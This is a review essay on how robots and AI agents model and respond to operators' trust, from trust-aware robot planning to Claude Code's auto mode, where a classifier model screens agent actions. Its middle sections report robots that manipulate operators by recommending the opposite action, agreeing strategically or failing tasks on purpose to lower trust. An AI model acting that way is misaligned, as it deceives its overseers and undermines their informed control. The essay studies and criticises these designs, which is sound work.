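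Robots that plan with an estimate of the operator's trust can show a cruder form of the problem. In simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a robot rewarded only for task results may deliberately recommend the opposite of the action it is trying to get the operator to take when trust is low, which the paper calls manipulation. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) removes this behaviour in simulation by adding a reward for gaining trust. The same reward would not make Heintzman and Williams's aid more honest, because its simulated operators trust it more when it agrees with them.

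### Keeping the advice and changing the explanation

An aid can respond to low trust without changing what it recommends. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions. After each decision, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

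The assistant therefore gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. At those moments, these explanations reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice) by up to 38%. Showing the same explanations all the time was less helpful. In another test, with a real language model, people's accuracy at moments of low or high trust was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them.

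Srinivasan and Thomason's evidence is better than Heintzman and Williams's, because real people used the advice and the researchers measured whether they were right to accept it. Their study also deals with both excessive trust and distrust. But the assistant relied on people reporting their trust after every question, which a busy search operator could not do. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, their methods were poor at detecting when it was very low or very high.

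They also recommended telling users that the system tracks their trust, and rejected manipulating users by misrepresenting what the AI believes. One of their own tests came close to such manipulation, with a message that did not help. When trust was low, the screen showed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

A search aid could also stay silent when it expects the operator to ignore its advice. In the earlier example, the operator's belief would then rise from 0.50 to 0.506 if the display still showed the aid's true capability. Agreement would raise it to 0.521, but to get agreement the aid would have to recommend the meadow while ranking the ravine higher. Heintzman and Williams did not test silence because their aid makes a suggestion in every round.

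## Robots that choose tasks according to the operator's trust

Heintzman and Williams's aid tried to increase the operator's reliance by agreeing with them. A robot that does physical work can also earn trust by succeeding, so the order of its tasks matters. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this idea in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) with a robot arm that cleared a table.

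The table held three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the operator could let it continue or step in and move the object by hand. This is management by exception. The team scored points for each object:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Operator steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

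If the operator thinks the robot will succeed with probability b, letting it take the glass is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) points on average, which is positive only if b is above 75%. For the can, b must be above 67%, while letting the robot take a bottle can never lose points. A wary operator therefore has good reason to stop the robot from taking the glass, but not from taking a bottle.

### Planning around something the robot cannot see

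Friday's planning method, a Markov decision process, assumes the agent can observe the current state. The table-clearing robot could detect which objects were left but not how much the operator trusted it. Chen and colleagues therefore used a partially observable Markov decision process, which also covers states the agent has to infer. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates them after every object, based on whether the operator stepped in and whether the robot succeeded. An algorithm works out in advance which object to take next for any set of probabilities, taking into account both the points and the effect on later trust.

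The robot's plan depends on how trust changes and how trust affects the operator's choices. Chen and colleagues estimated both from the responses of 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures. It stayed about the same or dropped slightly when people stepped in.

The model turns the operator's trust into a value of b for each object and calculates the chance that the operator lets the robot continue as 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v is the average number of points the operator expects. If b rises from 0.6 to 0.9, v for the glass rises from −1.8 to 1.8, so the chance of letting the robot continue rises from 14% to 86%. For a bottle, the same change in b raises the chance only from 65% to 71%.

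The same numbers show how much the robot can learn from an intervention. If the robot starts out thinking that both values of b are equally likely, the probability of the higher value drops from 50% to 14% when the operator stops it at the glass, but only to 45% when the operator stops it at a bottle. Bottles are therefore safe for building trust, but the robot learns little from them about how much the operator trusts it.

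The model of the operator's choices is rough. It predicts that an operator who is certain that the robot can move a bottle will still stop it 27% of the time. The model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), although it had two adjustable numbers per object instead of one.

### Fewer interventions with the same average trust

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored changes in trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and took the glass last. Suppose an operator would stop the robot from taking the glass 60% of the time at the start, but only 30% of the time after watching it move everything else. Taking the glass first then earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average, and taking it last earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

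In an online experiment with 201 people, teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points (p = 0.006). People intervened 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real robot, ten with each version. Teams with the trust-aware version again scored more points (p = 0.004). Nobody stopped it at the can, and people intervened 71% less often at the glass.

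The robot never failed in either experiment, so more trust was always better. A simpler robot that always took the safest object first would have taken the objects in much the same order without estimating trust. The experiments are good evidence for starting with low-risk tasks, but they don't show that a robot needs to track each operator's trust.

Average trust on the questionnaires did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the people who let the other robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once. This may have offset the effect of the extra interventions.

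### Failing on purpose

The best plan changes if the robot is bad at one of its tasks. Chen and colleagues next assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the operator should step in. Under this assumption, the robot reached for the glass first, while the operator was still wary enough to stop it.

The researchers then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot reached for the can first, to find out how much the operator trusted it. If the operator stepped in, trust was already low and the robot had no need to reduce it. If the operator did nothing, the robot failed with the bottles to reduce that trust and reached for the glass last, when the operator was likely to stop it.

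The robot gives up 0.9 points of reward by failing with three bottles. This is worthwhile if it makes the operator at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot try the glass, since 0.9 / 7.8 ≈ 0.12. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, that likelihood would have to drop by at least 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust. Maximizing trust can therefore harm the team, at least in the model. But the comparison does not show how much the deliberate failures added, because Chen and colleagues reported no score for a robot that could choose the order of its tasks but could not fail on purpose. They also did not test a robot that failed on purpose with people.

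Deliberate failure also misleads the operator, as strategic agreement does. The model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, and someone who discovered the deception might distrust the robot because of it. The model also treats trust as a single number for all tasks. An operator who judged bottles and glasses separately would learn little about how the robot handles glasses from seeing it drop a bottle. Chen and colleagues chose deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak. A robot that can speak could instead tell the operator that it usually drops wine glasses.

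### Warning the operator

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a more open method, which warns operators when they seem to rely on the agent too much or too little. Leaving a task to the agent counts as over-trust if the operator is more likely to succeed at it, and doing the task personally counts as under-trust if the agent is more likely to succeed.

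An online experiment tested warnings about over-trust. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes, and at each checkpoint they could inspect a picture themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a thunderstorm, and a gauge on the screen always showed its reliability. During the storm, participants were right in 86% to 90% of the inspections they did themselves.

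In four of the five groups, a warning appeared if a participant left the inspection to the drone during the storm and had also done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. The table covers 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 flew off the route and did not finish enough inspections.

| Warning | Share inspected by the person, good weather | Share inspected by the person, storm | Team accuracy, storm |
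|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The gauge alone did not significantly change people's behaviour, but all four warnings did. The written message ("This choice might not be a good idea") worked best. The group that saw it distinguished damaged road from sound road significantly better than the group without warnings, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Someone who does 63% of the inspections with 86% accuracy and leaves the rest to a drone with 50% accuracy should be right about 73% of the time, which is close to the group's result.

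The method detects reliance and infers trust from it. Inspecting a picture took about five seconds longer than leaving it to the drone, and participants had a time limit, so someone in a hurry could sensibly choose the drone without trusting it much. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying the operator's probability of success by a coefficient. Suppose the operator is right 75% of the time and the drone 70%. A coefficient of 0.9 lowers the operator's probability to 67.5%, which is below the drone's, so the warning does not appear.

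The written message was also close to an instruction, so people may have followed it without changing their opinion of the drone. The researchers knew in advance who was better at the task in each kind of weather, which a search team may not know. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts how a cue would change the likelihood that a person relies on the machine before deciding whether to show it.

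### Suggesting a different share of the work

An estimate of the operator's trust can also help an agent decide how much work to suggest. *Adaptive Task Allocation in Human-Machine Teams with Trust and Workload Cognitive Models* (Dubois and Le Ny, 2020) combines this estimate with workload. The team sorts a stream of events into interesting and uninteresting ones. Before each work period, the machine suggests what share the operator should handle, and the operator decides how much to do. The full account is in Dubois's French-language thesis, *Partage de tâches adaptatif dans une équipe humain-machine* (2020).

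In the model, the operator gets worse at spotting interesting events as their share grows, while the machine always finds 59% of the ones it handles. The values Dubois chose for the simulations give these results:

| Operator's share of the work | Interesting events found by the operator, out of those they handle | Interesting events found by the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 66% |
| 38% | 88% | 70% |
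| 60% | 62% | 61% |
| 80% | 32% | 37% |

The best share for the operator is about 38%, but an operator who distrusts the machine will do more than it suggests. Let a be the suggested share, T the operator's trust and T₀ the level of trust at which the operator follows the suggestion. The share that the operator actually does is:

W = a / (a + (1 − a)e^(5(T − T₀)))

If T₀ is 0.8 and trust is 0.5, an operator advised to do 38% of the work will do 73%. To get them to do 38%, the machine has to suggest 12%. Like the search-and-rescue aid, it sometimes suggests something other than what it calculates to be best.

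The machine has to infer trust from how much work the operator does, so Dubois also used a partially observable Markov decision process. Trust changed according to a simplified version of Gao and Lee's model. Over 5,000 simulations of 50 work periods, the adaptive suggestions produced an average reward of 946, which was 24% higher than the 763 produced by a constant suggestion of 38%. The adaptive method's results also varied less.

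Most of this advantage came from correcting for unpredictable changes in trust. When the simulated operators behaved exactly as the model predicted, the gain was below 10%. The advantage disappeared if the model overestimated the harm from a high workload by too much, but it remained when the model was wrong about how quickly trust changed. Dubois did not test the method with people or fit the trust model to data, so the 24% advantage depends heavily on the chosen values.

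### Why measures of trust disagree

Designers can measure operators' trust by asking about it, watching what operators do, or recording physiological signals. Chen and colleagues used a questionnaire with four questions, including how far a person could count on the robot to do its job. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) describes a method in which team members give trust scores throughout a task. Accounting for trust when allocating tasks made a larger difference to performance in bigger teams, but asking for scores also interrupts more people in those teams.

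Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, would use questionnaires to measure trust before a dangerous mission but not during it, when they would rely on signs such as how often operators step in and how they move. They also point out that people understand the words in a questionnaire differently. In an experiment they describe, 22 people each searched a large room with two robots, and some lost contact with the robots for a time. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said that no trust was left once it had been broken.

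An operator's behaviour is easy to record but depends on more than trust. With the same level of trust, an operator may let the robot take a bottle but stop it from taking a glass because the glass is riskier. This is one reason interventions can fall without any change in questionnaire scores, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Physiological signals are even harder to interpret. Webb and Hunt suggest that heart signals could reveal trust, but that heart rate could also reveal danger in the surroundings. A fast heart rate may therefore mean that the operator distrusts the robot, has sensed danger or has just been physically active. In *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction*, Singh, Roy and Chanel instead used heart signals to estimate workload in an experiment with an operator and a team of drones.

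Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that researchers also have to measure the system's performance.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

A robot that plans around trust also needs an estimate of how quickly trust changes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) studied this with 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants chose how widely to spread the robots while solving subtraction problems, and reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points.

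The researchers modelled trust at each step as:

T(next) = A × T + B × P + G

P measures how fast the robots have recently found survivors, relative to an expectation based on their average so far. G is a constant, and B is the effect of performance. Trust settles faster the further A is below 1. G, A and B can each differ between good performance (P at or above zero) and poor performance (P below zero). The researchers sorted people into three groups by their values of A.

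| Group | Share of people | A, poor performance | A, good performance | B, poor performance | B, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 24.2 | 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 | −2.7 | −4.8 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 | 0.971 | 202 | 114 |

Trust settled about four times as fast after poor performance as after good performance in the pessimistic group, and the reverse was true in the small optimistic group. The ambivalent group had similar values of A for both kinds of performance, but a shortfall in performance lowered their trust nearly three times as much as an equal surplus raised it. Even people who do not seem pessimistic may therefore commonly lose trust faster than they gain it.

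However, the values for the pessimistic group are strange. B is negative, so the model predicts that finding survivors faster slightly lowers these people's trust. Something other than performance may have caused many of the changes in trust they reported.

Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. All three group models had a lower maximum error, meaning the largest prediction error for anyone in the group, than a single model for everybody. The pessimistic and optimistic models also had lower maximum errors than the models fitted to individuals. But this comparison favours the group models, because the individual models' maximum covers everyone, while the optimistic group, judging by the percentages, had only about four members.

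An operator can lose trust in a robot that outperforms them if each failure lowers trust more than each success raises it. For example, if each success adds 2 points of trust and each failure removes 6, trust in a robot that succeeds 70% of the time falls by an average of 0.4 points per task, even if the operator would succeed only 60% of the time.

It is also unclear whether a robot should start with the tasks it is likely to fail. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that a failure lowers trust more when trust is high, so their trust-maximizing robot tried the glass first. But they also cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures lowered trust much more than later ones.

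### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that a team should aim for sufficient rather than maximum trust, which they call "trust satisficing". The amount needed depends on the situation. An operator may trust a slow rover enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not trust an unreliable drone enough to let it fly close to civilians.

When trust is too low for a task, the robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining a mistake. The team can also give the operator more control so that the task requires less trust. If a robot's abilities no longer suit the task, it should lower trust by warning the operator of its limits, which is more honest than failing on purpose. Webb and Hunt would always leave morally difficult decisions to people.

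In a "ladder of trust", each task requires a certain level of trust, and the team reassigns the task if its members have not reached that level. Suppose searching a meadow requires a trust of 4 out of 7 and flying over a crowd requires 6. If the operator's trust in the drone is 5, the drone can search the meadow alone, but the operator should fly it over the crowd. Each robot would keep separate estimates of how far it can rely on its teammates and how far they trust it.

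Under this proposal, a robot does not spend time winning more trust than the task needs. But it is a framework without a test of the whole system, and somebody has to decide how much trust each task requires. The operator's trust can also be high enough for a task but mistaken. If it is 6 because the drone has been lucky, the drone has the trust required for flying over the crowd without being safe enough to do so.

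### Using overrides instead of trust

An agent may not need to estimate trust if it can predict when the operator will override it. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) developed a rule for switching control based on the probability of an override, which they call override propensity. Under this rule, interventions are a way to give control to whichever party will do better, whereas Chen and colleagues' robot usually treated them as a loss to avoid.

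Suppose that the agent is in control and that control by the operator would lower the expected future cost by D. Let h be the cost of a takeover to the operator, such as the effort of switching attention, and p the probability that the override happens. Trying to override brings an average gain of pD − h, so it is worthwhile only if:

D > h / p

With a takeover penalty of 2, the operator's advantage must exceed 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 if the probability of an override is 0.8, and 2 / 0.2 = 10 if it is 0.2. The agent should therefore keep control longer when the operator is unlikely to step in.

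The agent can also request a handover, which adds a cost a but makes the transfer certain if the operator accepts. With a = 3, a request is worthwhile when D is above 2 + 3 = 5. If p is 0.2, the agent should therefore request a handover long before D reaches 10. In general, an override without a request is the best option for some values of D only if p is at least h / (h + a), which is 0.4 here. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator when p is below this threshold.

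(Their published conditions put the boundary for a handover at a / (1 − p), or 3.75 for this operator. That would transfer control for an advantage of 4 at a cost of 5, so the conditions seem to be wrong when p is below the threshold.)

The rule depends on p only because the model counts the takeover cost even when the override does not happen. That makes sense for an alert, which takes attention even when the operator ignores it. If the cost counted only when the operator took control, the average gain would be p(D − h), and the takeover would be worthwhile whenever D was above 2, whatever the value of p.

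To estimate p, the agent can count how often the operator has overridden it in the past, or update a running estimate after every step. If the estimate is 0.5 and each new observation has a weight of 10%, it rises to 0.55 after an override and falls to 0.45 without one. But the number of overrides depends on how often the robot needs correcting as well as on how attentive the operator is. An attentive operator who supervises an excellent robot will rarely override it, so the agent may wrongly predict that the operator would not step in during an emergency. Estimating how soon a user would reply to Friday posed a similar problem, although every question called for an answer.

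Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a target height. They set the override probability at 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end, and the rule used these true values.

| Who controls the drone | Average total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Simulated human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
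| Human when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Whoever the rule selects | 40.5 | 1.8 |

The rule incurred a 6% lower penalty than constant human control and an 11% lower penalty than constant control by the agent. Switching whenever the error was large did worst, which supports penalizing switches. However, the "human" was a second control program, and the descent lasted three seconds, which is hardly enough time for a real operator to notice a problem, take control and hand it back.

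## Coding agents that stop asking for approval of each step

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, provides data on how often operators step in during real work. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result. In 2026, software began approving the agent's actions, which had been one of the developer's tasks.

### From a prompt to an automated check

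Claude Code used to wait by default for the developer's approval before running commands or changing files, an arrangement known as management by consent. Developers can still choose this arrangement, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls Manual mode.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had already written a rule that let certain commands run without an approval prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with these prompts turned off altogether.

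Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the developer has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review them later.
3. A second AI model, the classifier, judges everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about it at more length before the final decision.

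The classifier compares each action with what the developer asked for. Suppose a developer asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of the code), and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approval goes back to the developer. The software decides first and the person is the fallback, which reverses Friday's usual order.

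The developer can interrupt at any time, but the agent does not announce an action and wait for an objection, so this is not management by exception either. For most risky actions, the classifier now has the authority the developer used to have.

### Who got the new default, and when

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that Team customers had to turn on. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Large companies and API customers still had to turn it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

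According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts in auto mode in interactive terminal sessions and in the code editor VS Code from version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, confirms that this applies on every plan. Non-interactive runs and a configuration for health data still start in Manual mode.

Anthropic did not change pinned settings, and it let everyone switch back. But the starting setting still matters, as it did with the dial in the MIT drone experiment, and some developers will have handed over approval by not changing it.

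### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the period when approval prompts were still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.

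Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when needed. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Developers who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing approval, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who dislike the tool probably never reach 750 sessions.

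The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to add missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm, so the interruptions are good evidence that people steer the agent but weak evidence that they guard against dangerous actions.

Interruptions were also fairly rare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions and reports that a typical session has about four turns. If each turn has an independent 9% chance of an interruption, about 31% of four-turn sessions will contain at least one (1 − 0.91⁴).

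The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. It cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

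### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that the users were careless, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of actions.

A controlled study provides stronger evidence. An outside research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. During each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. The automated check judged the same commands.

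| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the testers' poor results, because they missed about 83% even at the start. The later decline may also be partly because people who click through prompts quickly see more of them, and so make up a larger share of those still being tested.

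Anthropic commissioned the study and benefits if customers let its agent run for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, and they may not have known which commands were normal. Developers protecting their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch far more to match the check.

### Blocking harmless work

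A check's catch rate has to be weighed against how often it blocks harmless work, because a check that blocked every action would catch every dangerous command but be useless. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

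If 10 out of 10,000 actions are harmful, then at these rates the check will block about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks will be mistakes. But most blocks go back to the agent, which tries something else, so few of these false alarms reach a person. The company Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar check, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use it.

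The same example shows when a person should keep the task:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Person who catches 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Automated check that catches 83% | 1.7 |
| Careful person who catches 95% | 0.5 |

The careful reviewer prevents about one more harmful action than the check does. Reviewing all 10,000 actions at five seconds per prompt would take nearly 14 hours. That may be worthwhile for a live customer database but is surely a waste for a weekend project. Anthropic calls auto mode arguably a regression for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use).

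Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode has more of this harm overall. For example, if the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions, about six flagged manual sessions and seven flagged auto sessions would contain such harm. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

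### An independent test with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

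One group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the person the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
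|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because Yan's automated review never blocked anything and left every difficult decision to the person. A session with 18 actions is also too short to cause much fatigue.

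The results for rules are discouraging for working agreements like those planned for IMPACT. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules group blocked significantly less than the group asked to approve each action, but some of its members joined in a later round of recruitment, without random assignment.

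However, people sometimes want an action they did not request. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action agreed. In some of the cases Yan counts as failures to block, people may have been accepting useful help.

### Why people approve without looking closely

Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves a short command to run a script may not know what the script does.

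Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among the other developers. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), perhaps because people with more relaxed habits encounter more problems.

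Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve, without close review, four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secret files. The survey relies on self-reports, but the result suggests that an approval prompt should show people the change they would be approving.

Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what someone wants. An agent that learned from the 97% approval rate could easily infer that developers no longer wanted to be asked about anything. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference. They also want users to be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach.

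### Fewer, larger decisions

The same users who refused 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Perhaps people take larger decisions more seriously. A plan also describes the work in terms of the developer's goals, which the developer knows better than the agent does. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

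*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that ask the user to approve one plan instead of each step. Devin, another coding agent, adds a second review when the code is finished. A developer who would spend four minutes answering 60 prompts, at four seconds each, could spend that time reading one plan instead.

But the rejection rates don't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans than in individual commands. A developer may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, but has no reason to refuse most commands. Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands only in individual prompts, so a direct test would be to plant dangerous steps in plans.

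An agent can also take a harmful action while carrying out a harmless plan. For example, a developer who approves a plan to "clean up old branches" may not foresee that the agent will delete shared ones. Approving plans therefore complements a check on actions but cannot replace it. Asking for as few decisions as possible is also not always best. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end.

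For now, the evidence supports letting people decide what the agent should do while software screens its many small actions. The case for software screening is stronger than the case for leaving plans to people, because researchers have measured how often people miss dangerous commands but not how often they miss dangerous plans.

### Expectations that carry over between tasks

A developer who has watched an agent write good code may also expect it to choose safe commands. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI for three tasks, in random order, with ten questions each. The AI was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. For each question, participants either answered themselves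 or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an expectation 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict because an AI's success at one task may be some evidence about its general quality. But it was poor evidence here, because the AI's accuracy differed so much between tasks.

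Participants also learned slowly within each task. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from nine earlier results. After one correct answer, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, raises the estimate by (100 − 60) / (9 + 1) = 4 points, to 64%. Participants typically moved about half as far, which in this example would be 62%.

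People left more questions to the AI when they thought it was accurate, and fewer when they were confident in their own ability. A developer has even less chance to correct a mistaken belief about either, because nobody shows them the right answer after each approval. Most careless approvals do no harm, so the developer may take them as evidence that looking closely was unnecessary.

### Work that people want to keep

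*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages. Work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93) were lower, and mental health and emotional support was lowest (1.51). People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

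Trust in the AI predicted automation much more strongly than worry about losing a fulfilling activity did. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more automation, while each extra point of worry went with only 0.08 points less. Most participants had a positive attitude to AI, so these averages may be too high for the general public.

Many participants said in their own words that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they approved important changes. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping the ability to review, choose or make the final decision, although other participants may have taken this for granted.

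Developers also keep some work for themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Approving commands offers little understanding or practice, and few people are likely to miss it for its own sake. But 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.
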